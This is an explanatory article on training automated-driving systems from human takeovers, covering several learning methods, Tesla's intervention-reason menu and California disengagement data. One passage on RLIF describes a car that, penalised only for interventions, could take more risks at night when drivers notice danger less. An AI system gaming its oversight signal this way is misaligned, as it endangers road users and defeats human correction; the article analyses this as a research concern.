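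All of this assumes that there is only one decision, that the person is rational, that the machine can ask questions without any downside, and that the person and the machine both know the rules of the game. But drivers take over many times, and a car can learn from each takeover before the next.

### The driving that follows a takeover

A robot stops when a person presses its off button, but a driver who takes over from a car goes on to choose her own path, which the car can record. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, she has rejected the car's plan and then given a demonstration.

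What a driver does after taking over can help show why she took over. In the earlier example, which allowed for some unrelated takeovers, the probability of danger after a takeover was 38%. Suppose that 60% of drivers who take over because of danger brake hard within a second, compared with 2% of other drivers who take over. If the car records hard braking, the probability rises to 95%. Suppose also that half the drivers with an unrelated reason leave at the next exit, compared with 2% of everyone else. If she takes the exit instead, the probability of danger falls to 4%.

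Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, designed a method that learns from the driving before a takeover as well as after it. They assume that an expert has some standard of driving that is good enough. She leaves the car alone while it meets this standard, even if she would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. Their program learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and each recorded trip imposes three kinds of constraint:

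- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the car's actions well before a takeover, which the expert accepted.
- Q(s, a) > B for the car's last few actions before she took over.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that she took herself and every alternative a′.

B is the boundary between good enough and bad. Someone has to decide how many of the car's last actions before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps, or about 3 metres, because their car planned that far ahead and had usually been heading for trouble throughout that distance.

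The new method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. A program that only imitated the expert had not learned to do this after 24 complete demonstrations. Imitation commonly fails this way because a small error takes the car into situations that the demonstrations never covered. The new method succeeded with 311 recorded steps of expert driving. An existing method called HG-DAgger, which imitates what the expert does during interventions and ignores the rest, needed only 223.

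But HG-DAgger's car weaved along the track, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. It had learned mostly from an expert rescuing the car from a wall, so it had seen many sharp swerves and little ordinary driving. The new method could also learn from the smooth stretches where the expert had not intervened. Spencer and colleagues prove that a program trained only on recoveries can be arbitrarily bad at staying out of trouble. They also prove that a program can learn to stay within the acceptable region using only emergency stops, without seeing any expert driving.

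The method relies on the assumption that the car's driving was acceptable until shortly before a takeover. This is reasonable for an expert who is watching a model car and has instructions to intervene consistently, but a customer on a long motorway journey may leave the car alone because she is looking at the scenery. The results also depend on how readily the expert intervenes. In simulations, an expert who stepped in too readily kept the car out of situations from which it could have learned, while a very tolerant one hardly taught it anything.

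Another weakness of imitation is that the driver may not rescue the car well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to slam on the brakes at the last moment, when it should have learned not to get so close. Their method, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, treats the takeover itself as a penalty:

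reward = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and 0 for every other step

Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as possible over time, so it learns to avoid both the last step before a takeover and the earlier steps that tend to lead to it. Nobody has to decide how far back the mistake began. The expert can be a poor driver as long as she recognizes poor driving. Luo and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the trained program can fall short of the best possible one. That limit depends on how well the expert acts in ordinary imitation, but in RLIF it depends on how well she acts or how well she judges, whichever is better.

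The RLIF experiments used simulated experts who intervened 95% of the time when their own action would have been clearly better than the program's, and 5% of the time otherwise. In a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, an expert that reached only 15% of the reference score trained an RLIF program that scored 108%, compared with 25% for HG-DAgger. When experts intervened at random, RLIF did worse on average in all three simulated tasks, as expected if the timing of interventions carries information. But it still averaged 91% in the hopping task, so good timing cannot explain all of its advantage there.

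Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. It could fit a peg into a tight hole every time after about 20 minutes, and unfold a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds of training. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) combine the two approaches in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their mobile robots learn from interventions and demonstrations as they operate, without a reward function or any earlier training.

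RLIF can tolerate some takeovers that are unrelated to the car's driving. If drivers took over to stop for coffee equally often whatever the car was doing, the extra penalties would fall evenly on everything it did and wouldn't change which driving scored best. But people stop for coffee near service stations, so a car that treated each of these takeovers as a penalty might learn that staying in its lane there was bad.

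The penalty also gives an RLIF program a different aim from that of the robot in the off-switch game. The program scores well if people seldom intervene, whatever the reason. If drivers notice danger more slowly at night, a car could reduce its penalties by taking more of its risks after dark. The robot in the off-switch game has no incentive to do this, because it benefits from a person's decision only when she can tell whether its action is good for her.

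## Training driving systems on takeover records

Spencer and colleagues trained their model car with an expert who was told to step in consistently. A company with cars on the road has messier data, which records what ordinary drivers and safety testers did but usually not why. Training on these records poses three problems. The car's mistake comes before the takeover, so the software most needs to learn about the moments before the driver grabs the wheel. Drivers often react late, so their steering may show how to get a car out of trouble but not how to avoid it. And some drivers take over when the car has made no mistake.

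### What a late takeover teaches

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives several reasons why people intervene late. A supervisor may be distracted, or may not notice a small error until it has grown. She may also notice the error but wait to see whether the car recovers, and she is more likely to wait as the car improves and she comes to trust it.

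To measure the harm of late interventions, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on three equal-sized sets of interventions. A program acted as the expert because people cannot control such a robot by hand. They used HG-DAgger, a training method that imitates only the expert's interventions. The robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert had reacted quickly and 3,343 when it had reacted slowly, and its runs ended early about three times as often with the slow expert.

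They then had people supervise a car in a simple motorway simulator. HG-DAgger's car crashed or left the road in 85% of test runs. Spencer and colleagues' method did so in every run, because it treats driving well before an intervention as acceptable, and with a slow supervisor much of that driving was already bad. Zhu and colleagues also tried labelling a longer stretch as bad, covering all of the last 30 steps before an intervention, but the car learned poorly, probably because many of those steps were fine.

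Their solution was to ask the supervisor afterwards how late she had been, on a scale from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed, or she could no longer prevent a crash). The program then compares stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor intervened in one stretch and an equally tolerant or stricter one let another pass, the first stretch was probably worse. The program does not rank the two stretches if a strict supervisor stopped the first and a distracted supervisor let the second pass, since the second may have been just as bad.

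With this information, the failure rate on the motorway fell to 34%. It was 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' answers with the tolerance level they had asked the supervisors to aim for, so the answers were useful. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. The failure rate was 24% at a roundabout, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and 40% at a junction, compared with 45%. The method also needs supervisors to rate their own lateness, and ordinary drivers' logs contain no such ratings.

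### Looking back for a surprise

Without a rating, a developer has to work out from the recording when the problem began. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the first moment when another road user behaved unlike anything in the planner's training data. They reason that a planner trained by trial and error usually drives well in familiar situations and fails in unfamiliar ones.

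A neural network trained on the planner's past drives predicts where each nearby road user could be one second later. The program samples 1,000 possible positions from the network, fits a probability distribution to them and compares the road user's actual position with it. If that position had a probability below 0.01%, it counts as a surprise. The program searches the recording up to the takeover and marks each road user's first surprise as the point where the reason for the takeover began. In one case, a pedestrian who seemed likely to give way sped up instead, and the program marked the moment she began to accelerate. If nobody did anything surprising, the program labels the takeover "casual" and discards it.

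Otherwise, it builds a simulation of the event for the planner to practise in. In some runs, the road user repeats the surprising behaviour exactly as recorded and reacts to the car only afterwards. In others, the road user reacts to the car from the moment the surprise would have begun, so the surprise usually doesn't happen. Mixing the two is meant to teach the planner to cope with a pedestrian who runs into the road, but not to stop for every pedestrian.

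Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases where a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 where an overtaking vehicle cut back in. They trained planners on fewer than 5% of the cases. A planner passed a test if it neither crashed nor got stuck:

| Training | Passed, person rushing across | Passed, vehicle cutting in |
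|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | 55% | 58% |
| Practice from a random starting point | 49% | 50% |
| Practice from the first surprise | 82% | 81% |

The results depended on where practice started. With a random starting point, the car got stuck in 39% of the tests with a person rushing across, which suggests that it had become too cautious. When practice started at the takeover itself, the planner hardly improved, because it was then too late to correct the mistake. Starting as early as possible was not best either. However, all of this driving was simulated, and both kinds of case involve the surprising behaviour that the program was built to find.

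The evidence that the program can recognize casual takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, treated each as though a driver had casually taken over at that moment, and found that the program gave no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them. The figure rose to 99.7% when the program ignored road users more than 20 metres away. But nobody had taken over in these frames, so the test shows only that the program rarely finds a surprise in uneventful driving. It doesn't show whether the program can tell when a driver in a busy street had no good reason to intervene.

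Small error rates can also add up if the program checks many frames in each recording. If each of ten frames had an independent 7.5% chance of a false alarm, the program would wrongly find a reason for 54% of casual takeovers. With the 20-metre limit, that share would fall to about 3%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DRARL on faults outside the planner. They put rubbish in the path of a simulated car whose perception system overlooked it, and a second program, standing in for the driver, stopped the car. DRARL correctly found no fault in the planner in 94.7% of 600 frames. Discarding such a takeover makes sense when training the planner, but it can still give engineers useful evidence about perception, as when a driver steers round a lost tyre that the cameras missed.

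### Preferring the correction to the car's own plan

DRARL uses the driver's action only to mark when the trouble ended, and doesn't learn from how the driver drove afterwards. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the system first to imitate the driver's correction, and then to prefer it to what the system itself would have done.

The second step is useful because imitation makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one. For each recorded moment of a takeover, training reduces

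loss = log σ(−γ) − log σ(k × [log π(correction) − log π(own choice)] − γ)

Here π is the probability the system gives an action, and its own choice is the action with the highest current probability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and k and γ are constants, both set to 0.1. Apart from γ, which requires a clear margin, this is the Boltzmann model of a choice between two options. The loss is zero once the correction is the system's first choice, so that case then contributes nothing to training.

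Liu and colleagues used a rule-based program, PDM-Lite, instead of a human to take over from the driving system. PDM-Lite had access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the system's by more than a fixed amount. The researchers collected between about 5,800 and 8,600 samples in each of five rounds, discarded the few in which PDM-Lite had driven badly, and retrained the system each time.

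Liu and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score, which combines how much of a route the car completes with deductions for violations, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes it finished on time without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. In a test of each step's contribution, imitation alone raised this success rate to 29.82%, preference alone to 33.18% and the two together to 34.88%. The gains levelled off after the fourth round, which they attribute to limits of the underlying system. For example, it could detect traffic lights but not tell their colour.

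PDM-Lite is never distracted and never takes over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, so these results are weak evidence about late or casual takeovers by people. The steering rule also treats a difference from PDM-Lite's steering as a fault, though two good drivers may take different lines round a parked van, and a human supervisor would often let the car take its own. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *RoG-DAgger* and add that TakeAD's rules may trigger a takeover too late, when the car has already failed.

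### Adding a warning before the takeover

TakeAD learns only from what happens after the expert takes control. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, also uses the second before the takeover. Its method, TakeVLA, trains a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images and text, writes a short sentence about what the car should do and why, and then plans a path and speed that depend partly on that sentence.

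The expert is again PDM-Lite. It takes over for 2.5 seconds when the car still hasn't slowed behind another vehicle half a second after the expert would have, when a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, or when the car is stuck in heavy traffic. Gao and colleagues count every such takeover as a failure by the car.

In the second before a takeover, the expert has not yet driven, so there is no correction to imitate. But the program can use the rule that is about to trigger the takeover to write the sentence the model should have produced. If the expert's standard description would be to decelerate behind the vehicle ahead, the new label might be to stop now to avoid a collision. In these frames, training corrects only the model's words, not its steering or speed. Since the model has learned to drive in line with its words, an earlier warning should make it slow down earlier.

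The final stage, which Gao and colleagues call Scenario Dreaming, trains the model in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. The model generates eight responses to each scene. Each response loses points for straying from the expert's path, and another 30 points for each time step in which the car overlaps another vehicle. Training favours the responses that score better than the rest of the group.

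After three rounds, the driving score on Bench2Drive had risen from 84.79 to 89.72 and the success rate from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed, had risen by 11.76%. Gao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time during the first round:

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Time to collision |
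|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings in the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With Scenario Dreaming | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The takeovers account for most of the first round's improvement in success. The warnings hardly changed how many routes the car completed, but they made it keep a greater distance. The system learned best when takeovers and the seconds before them made up about 20% of its training examples. Its driving got worse with a larger share, and was worst when it trained on nothing else. Takeovers happen in unusual situations, and a system trained only on them seems to lose its ability to handle ordinary driving.

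A warning is useful only if the recommended response would have worked. Zhong and colleagues simulated PDM-Lite's response in the moments before a collision, and in about 30% of the samples its plan still led to a crash. They attribute this to three weaknesses: PDM-Lite tends to brake along its existing path even when the car needs to steer, takeovers come too early or too late, and the expert relies on information that the learning system doesn't have. They also point out that TakeVLA uses one kind of warning for the whole second, although a car two metres from a lorry may need a different path and speed from one ten metres away.

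Zhong and colleagues' own expert considers paths to either side as well as braking. It takes over when braking alone would no longer prevent a crash but some other plan still would. It ignores road users that the learning system's camera cannot see, since the system could not have reacted to them. This expert completes 81.81% of routes without a fault, compared with 92.27% for PDM-Lite. Yet systems trained on its corrections succeeded on 73.51% of routes, compared with 66.66% for a conventional method using PDM-Lite, though the two methods also differed in when the expert took over. Leaving out the moments before the takeover reduced success to 68.04%.

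That makes their method about as good on Bench2Drive as TakeVLA, which reached 73.73%. TakeAD reached only 40.83%, but it started with a much weaker system, so the gap doesn't show that its way of interpreting takeovers is worse.

### Moving a real driver's correction earlier

All three problems arise together in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before a takeover and the 30 seconds after. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162. About 36% concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles.

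To deal with late reactions, Ren and colleagues take the path that the car really followed and shift the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds:

new path(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

In this formula, p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, and Δ is the shift. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the new path begin where the car is now.

In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second has a stationary lorry 90 metres ahead. The driver waits two seconds, then takes over and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car travels 40 metres before she brakes and 40 while braking, so it stops 10 metres from the lorry. If the same braking is shifted 1.5 seconds earlier, the car travels only 10 metres before braking and stops 40 metres from the lorry. This is safer, but a driver who had noticed the lorry that early would probably have braked more gently. Shifting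 a turn is riskier, because the car may turn before it reaches the side road. Some of the shifted paths did leave the drivable area.

The shifted paths are therefore only candidates. The driving system supplies 32 plans for the next six seconds, and the program makes three random variations of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this gives 134 candidates, including some that would be reasonable if the takeover was unnecessary. A neural network called the scorer then rates each candidate using what the car's sensors detected.

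The scorer learns from two signals. One rewards it for giving a high score to the candidate closest to what the car and driver really did, but this counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover. The other applies only in those six seconds, and adds a penalty of

log(1 + exp(recorded score − score of the alternatives))

where the second score is a kind of average over the other candidates. If the recorded path scores 2 points above the alternatives, the penalty is 2.13, and if it scores 2 points below, the penalty is 0.13. The scorer therefore learns to distrust what happened just before a takeover without being told which alternative was better. This is a cautious reading of the evidence. The driver rejected what the car was doing, but she never saw its other plans and did not choose between them.

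If a recorded six-second path starts one second before a takeover, the human driver is in control for the last five seconds. The scorer also treats this path as suspect, because she may have taken over too late.

Finally, the program builds the training examples for the driving system. In the six seconds before a takeover, it replaces the recorded path with the best candidate if that candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher. It did so in about 34% of the frames sampled and left all other driving as recorded.

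Ren and colleagues tested the retrained system in scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings, where software renders what the cameras and laser sensors would detect as the car moves along a new path. The original system passed 70.87% of 587 valid cases. Direct imitation of the recordings raised this to 75.30%, and the new method raised it to 81.60%, 37 more cases than imitation. In one case, the original system braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared for a pedestrian and hit him. The retrained system braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and almost stopped.

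Direct imitation helped most with left turns across oncoming traffic, where success rose from 42.55% to 63.83%. But when other vehicles cut in, it failed in five more of the 245 cases than the original system. The new method improved on both.

Several further tests show which parts mattered:

- With corrections shifted by only 0.5 seconds, success was 75.25%. Adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it to just 75.93%, while adding 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%.
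- Without the random variations of the system's own plans, success fell to 73.23%, so shifting the driver's correction was not enough. With five variations of each plan instead of three, it was 78.62%.
- When the program could replace any recorded automated driving with a higher-scoring candidate, however small the difference, it replaced 78% of the sampled paths before takeovers, and success was 79.36%.

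TakeAD assumes that the correction is better than the system's own plan. Ren and colleagues trained a second scorer on preferences of that kind, and the resulting driving system passed 76.31% of cases, while their own system passed 81.39% of the same cases. This suggests that the assumption suits human drivers less well than it suits a rule-based expert, though the comparison did not test TakeAD itself.

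The tests are limited because the surrounding traffic replays the log. If the retrained car brakes earlier, the driver behind doesn't slow down, and a driver who was about to cut in does so exactly as before. Replayed traffic can cause collisions that real drivers would avoid, and it can hide collisions that real drivers might cause by reacting to the car's unfamiliar behaviour. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues avoided replay in part of their training, warning that a planner may learn to handle one fixed sequence of movements.

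The checks that Ren and colleagues describe also mainly cover collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs. They would not show whether the car took the right exit, although navigation was the largest category of takeover. They would not penalize unnecessary braking either.

### What each method assumes about the driver

The four methods would treat the same takeover differently. In the example from the beginning, a driver takes the wheel to leave the motorway at an exit that is not on the planned route. If no other road user has done anything unusual, DRARL correctly discards the takeover. TakeAD would train the driving system to favour the exit over the planned route. TakeVLA would need the reason for the takeover before it could write a warning, and it has no rule for this case. Ren and colleagues' program would treat the previous six seconds as suspect and might move the turn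 earlier, unless the scorer rated one of the car's own plans higher.

If the exit had been on the route and the car was about to miss it, TakeAD and the program by Ren and colleagues would learn something useful from the takeover. DRARL would still discard the takeover, because it looks for surprising behaviour by other road users and so misses the car's own mistakes in ordinary traffic.

| Method | Assumption about the driver | Likely sign that it is wrong |
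|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | She has a reason that concerns the planner only if another road user did something surprising. | Drivers keep taking over at the same places, and the program keeps discarding the records. |
| Liu and colleagues | Her correction is better than the car's own choice. | The car copies late braking and sharp swerves, or leaves its route without cause. |
| Gao and colleagues | She takes over because the car has failed, for a known reason, and the car should have reacted a second earlier. | The car slows for dangers that aren't there, or gives the right warning but still crashes. |
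| Ren and colleagues | The driving just before she took over was probably poor, and her response may have been right but late. | The car turns or brakes too early, including where earlier drivers took over for reasons of their own. |

An engineer could check the first assumption by reading a sample of the discarded records, and the others by comparing takeovers for which drivers had given reasons, for example through a menu like Tesla's. Driving scores alone might not reveal a mistake. A car that had learned to brake needlessly would have a longer time to collision and would pass most collision checks. Its drivers would notice, but many would press the accelerator, and if that did not end the automated driving, there would be no takeover to learn from.

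## How Tesla and California record the reasons for takeovers

For several months in 2026, Tesla asked drivers why they had taken the wheel, using a menu that appeared on the car's screen after a takeover. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has instead required companies that test automated cars to report how often automated driving ended and in what circumstances. Tesla and the DMV both changed their approach in 2026.

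### What drivers say about their takeovers

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or FSD Beta, an early version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Autopilot is meant for motorways, while FSD Beta also drove on ordinary streets. Both need a driver who watches the road and can step in at any moment.

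Many people had taken over because the car drove badly. It jerked the wheel, drifted towards the next lane, chose a bus lane or ran a red light. Others had acted before anything went wrong. One driver, waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, pressed the accelerator, "not willing to find out" how the car would handle it. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

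Some drivers took over because their passengers were uncomfortable or other drivers were angry. Another switched FSD Beta off after seeing a woman with a dog standing at a corner. The driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit them, but expected it to turn so clumsily that the woman would think badly of whoever was driving.

In other cases, drivers took over although the car had done nothing wrong. They were in a hurry, enjoyed driving on a winding road or wanted to accelerate hard from a traffic light. Several switched the software off when they were tired because they knew they could not supervise it attentively enough. In the earlier takeover example, by contrast, inattention only made takeovers rarer.

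The interviews show how varied the reasons are, but not how common each one is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited people through Tesla forums and social media, 91% were men, and the software has changed a lot since. The paper also counts leaving the system off for a whole trip as a disengagement, so some answers explain why people did not use FSD Beta rather than why they took over from it. A record of takeovers would miss these people, such as one driver who stopped using the system for about a month after it braked hard on an open road.

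### When the car ends the automated driving

Nordhoff and De Winter asked separately about disengagements that the car had started. The software disengaged when it detected an internal error, could not handle the road, or classified the driver as inattentive. This classification could be wrong, and one participant said that sunglasses had set off the warning. Nordhoff and De Winter also list functions that the system lacks as a cause, citing a 2021 paper by Gershon and colleagues.

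A system-initiated disengagement is evidence of what the software detected, but not of the driver's preferences, because she made no choice. System-initiated and driver-initiated disengagements can be hard to separate, though. When the car sounds an alarm for the driver to take over, she may end the automated driving by taking the wheel, even though the car started the process. Nordhoff and De Winter classify sudden, needless braking as system-initiated, yet one of the drivers they quote reacted to it by disengaging Autopilot.

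In its 2022 release notes, which Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta 10.11* reproduces, Tesla warned drivers that they would lose access to the software after five forced disengagements, each of which followed several warnings for inattention. Takeovers did not count against drivers, and Tesla described them as "expected from the driver".

### Tesla's menu

In 2023 Tesla began letting drivers send a voice message after taking over. Answering was optional, and the prompt on the screen disappeared after a few seconds. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, FSD v14.3.2 changed this in late April 2026 by keeping the prompt on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a message, even if she had parked in the meantime. Tesla did not announce the change except by revising the release notes afterwards. In the notes for v14.3.3,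 printed in Tesla Oracle's report on that update, Tesla invites drivers to help improve the software "by selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over".

Tesla revised the menu repeatedly:

| Time in 2026 | Reasons a driver could choose |
|---|---|
| Late April | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other |
| A few days later | Navigation replaced Other |
| 1 May | Navigation, Preference, Discomfort, Critical |
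| By June | Navigation, Parking, Critical, Other |

Navigation replaced Other because drivers had complained that they had no good way to report a wrong route. The 1 May version also took up less of the screen. Earlier versions had covered controls such as the climate settings and the map. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design*, the new one let drivers use the other controls and answer later. They still could not swipe it away.

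The meaning of an answer depends on the alternatives, as it did with the traveller who asked for "the JetBlue flight". In May, a driver who took over because she felt uneasy beside a lorry could press Discomfort, but in June she had to choose between Critical and Other. More drivers could therefore have pressed Critical in June than in May even if the cars drove no worse.

The same problem affects the one result Tesla has made public. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called parking problems the top reason for takeovers. He also announced that FSD would learn to copy drivers' parking habits at places they often visit. The menu in April had no Parking option, so drivers would have recorded parking problems under the other categories. Navigation was the largest category among the Chinese takeovers that Ren and colleagues used for training.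 The difference could come from the cars, the drivers or the lists of reasons.

Still, the answers probably helped Tesla decide what to build. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's participants had wanted to show the car how to back into the driveway and have it repeat the manoeuvre. The release notes for FSD v15, which began to reach customers in November 2026, include parking based on each driver's history.

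### What the answers were worth

In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the writer says he sometimes takes over to back into a parking space so that he can charge his car. He pressed Preference and worried that Tesla would count this as a complaint. Preference describes his reason fairly well. It would mislead Tesla only if engineers took it to mean that he disliked how the car drove, when he wanted something the car could not yet do.

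Random answers are a more serious problem. Several drivers told Electrek that they tapped any option to clear the screen, because none matched their reason. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were so annoyed that they pressed Critical every time. Nobody has published a count of these answers, but a moderate number could obscure the genuine ones.

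As a hypothetical example, suppose 4 in 100 takeovers are critical and drivers label all 4 correctly. If drivers also press Critical for a quarter of the other 96, Tesla receives 28 critical labels, and only one in seven is correct.

The older, optional prompt had a different weakness. Suppose that 80% of drivers answer it after a critical takeover and 10% after any other, and that they all answer truthfully. Tesla then receives about 13 answers, of which a quarter are critical. This also greatly overstates how common critical takeovers are, but an engineer can trust each answer. The compulsory menu gives her an answer for nearly every takeover, but most of those marked Critical are false. Truthful answers from volunteers would be more useful for finding examples of dangerous driving. To estimate how often it happens, she would need to know how many drivers ignore the optional prompt or how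 many press Critical falsely on the compulsory menu.

Drivers had found that they could quickly avoid answering by pressing the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice message and closed the menu. Infobae reports that by June Tesla had blocked this by making every message last at least three seconds, so that choosing a reason was quicker. The change will have reduced the number of empty messages, which Tesla could at least recognize as missing answers, but it also gave drivers who did not want to answer good reason to press whichever option was nearest.

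The menu also appeared just after a driver took over, when she might be avoiding a crash. Electrek objected that having to respond to a prompt could distract her. Letting drivers answer later reduced this problem, but the screen still changed at that moment.

### How recording takeovers changes them

Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that cars that reason about goals and talk to their drivers help produce the behaviour they observe. In one example, a car nears unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. He glances at the road and says he is ready. He may have understood the situation, or he may just have done what the car asked. The car therefore can't treat the glance it prompted like one he made on his own.

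Feng writes about cars that let the driver do something else until the car needs her, and does not discuss Tesla's menu, but the menu could have a similar effect. A driver who knows she will have to answer a question after taking over has a small reason to put up with minor faults. In the earlier takeover example with β at 1, the driver took over from a safe plan 27% of the time. If the menu lowered the value of taking over from −1 to −1.5 units, that would fall to 18%, and the probability of danger after a takeover would rise from 3.6% to 5.3%. Each takeover would be slightly better evidence of danger, and Tesla would see about a third fewer takeovers even though the cars drove exactly as before.

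FSD v14.3.3 gave drivers a stronger reason to wait by adding a counter that showed how far the car had driven since the last intervention. The app also recorded the driver's longest streak. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester quoted by Tesla Oracle, warned that the counter rewards people for not disengaging when they might need to. A driver protecting a long streak may take over late or not at all. Late takeovers are also worse for training, as Zhu and colleagues found when a slow expert taught their simulated robot.

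No published data show whether the counter had this effect. Because v14.3.3 also contained better driving software, a fall in takeovers after its release would not show that the counter caused it. The counter seems inconsistent with the 2022 release notes, in which Tesla told drivers that it expected them to take over.

Feng recommends recording when a system prompts and when it does not, and comparing prompts in randomized simulator experiments. Otherwise, a prompt may seem to work only because the system used it in easier situations. Tesla could apply the idea by picking one in twenty takeovers at random and asking the driver the reason once the car has parked. Drivers would have less reason to press a button just to dismiss the question, and nobody would have to answer while driving. Some would forget why they had taken over, but a short recording of the event could remind them.

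### What replaced the menu

FSD v15 has no menu. Teslarati reported this when the first customers received the software in November 2026, but its writer doesn't know whether Tesla gave in to complaints or no longer needed the answers. The writer expects Tesla's software to infer the reasons automatically. Such software would resemble the program by Zhou and colleagues that discards casual takeovers, and would have the same difficulty with reasons that don't show in the recording. The answers drivers gave between April and November could help train or check it, if Tesla can tell which ones were sincere.

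Tesla also claims that v15 improves "the critical intervention rate by 25x", according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared v15 with. In the example with 28 critical labels, a company could report a sevenfold improvement just by changing the definition, if it first counted drivers' answers and later counted only the 4 genuine cases. There is no evidence that Tesla did this, and its figure may come from simulations or from engineers reviewing recordings, but nobody outside the company can check.

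Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, went further and wrote that v15 is 25 times safer than v14. Fewer critical interventions would not be enough to show that, because the safety of a supervised car also depends on how many of its mistakes the driver catches. Tesla's collision figures have the same limitation, because they measure the car and its driver together. Over 12 months, the company counted about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, and 2.0 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. It counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact. Nobody has independently audited these figures. If the driver corrects a dangerous software mistake in time, no collision occurs, and only a record of takeovers would show the mistake.

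v15 handles one small decision, whether to slow down for a speed camera, without asking drivers for a reason. A driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and if she does this twice at the same camera, the car remembers the place and stops slowing there. The release notes explain this, so the second press works as a convention that a driver who has read them can use to teach the car as well as to speed up. Other drivers may change how the car behaves later without meaning to.

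### California's yearly count

Companies need a permit to test automated cars on California's public roads. Under the old rules, permit holders reported each year how far their cars had driven and how many disengagements had occurred. FSD (Supervised) counts as driver assistance, so these reports did not include takeovers by Tesla's customers.

Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group, published figures from the DMV's data for the year from December 2024. It was arguing that Uber should not launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology, so its choice of figures was not neutral, but the divisions are correct. The last column adds a 95% range for each rate:

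| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000–99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000–22,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570–740 |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If Zoox's cars averaged 12.2 disengagements over this distance, they would have 20 or more only 2.5% of the time. If they averaged 30.9, they would have 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the miles by these two averages gives about 99,000 and 39,000 miles per disengagement. Zoox's range is wide because it is based on only 20 disengagements.

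The three ranges do not overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the order. But the calculation assumes disengagements are independent. If one software fault caused ten of them in a week, the true uncertainty would be greater. Even a precise rate would not show whose cars are safest.

### Why the rate does not rank safety

Test drivers differ in how cautious they are. Two companies could test identical cars on identical roads, where the car plans something dangerous twice in 100,000 miles and the driver always catches it. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt, which adds 20 precautionary takeovers over the same distance. The second tells them to wait until they are sure, which adds only one. The first company reports about 4,500 miles per disengagement and the second about 33,300. The second seems seven times better, although the cars are the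 same. It might be more dangerous, because a driver who waits to be sure will sometimes take over too late.

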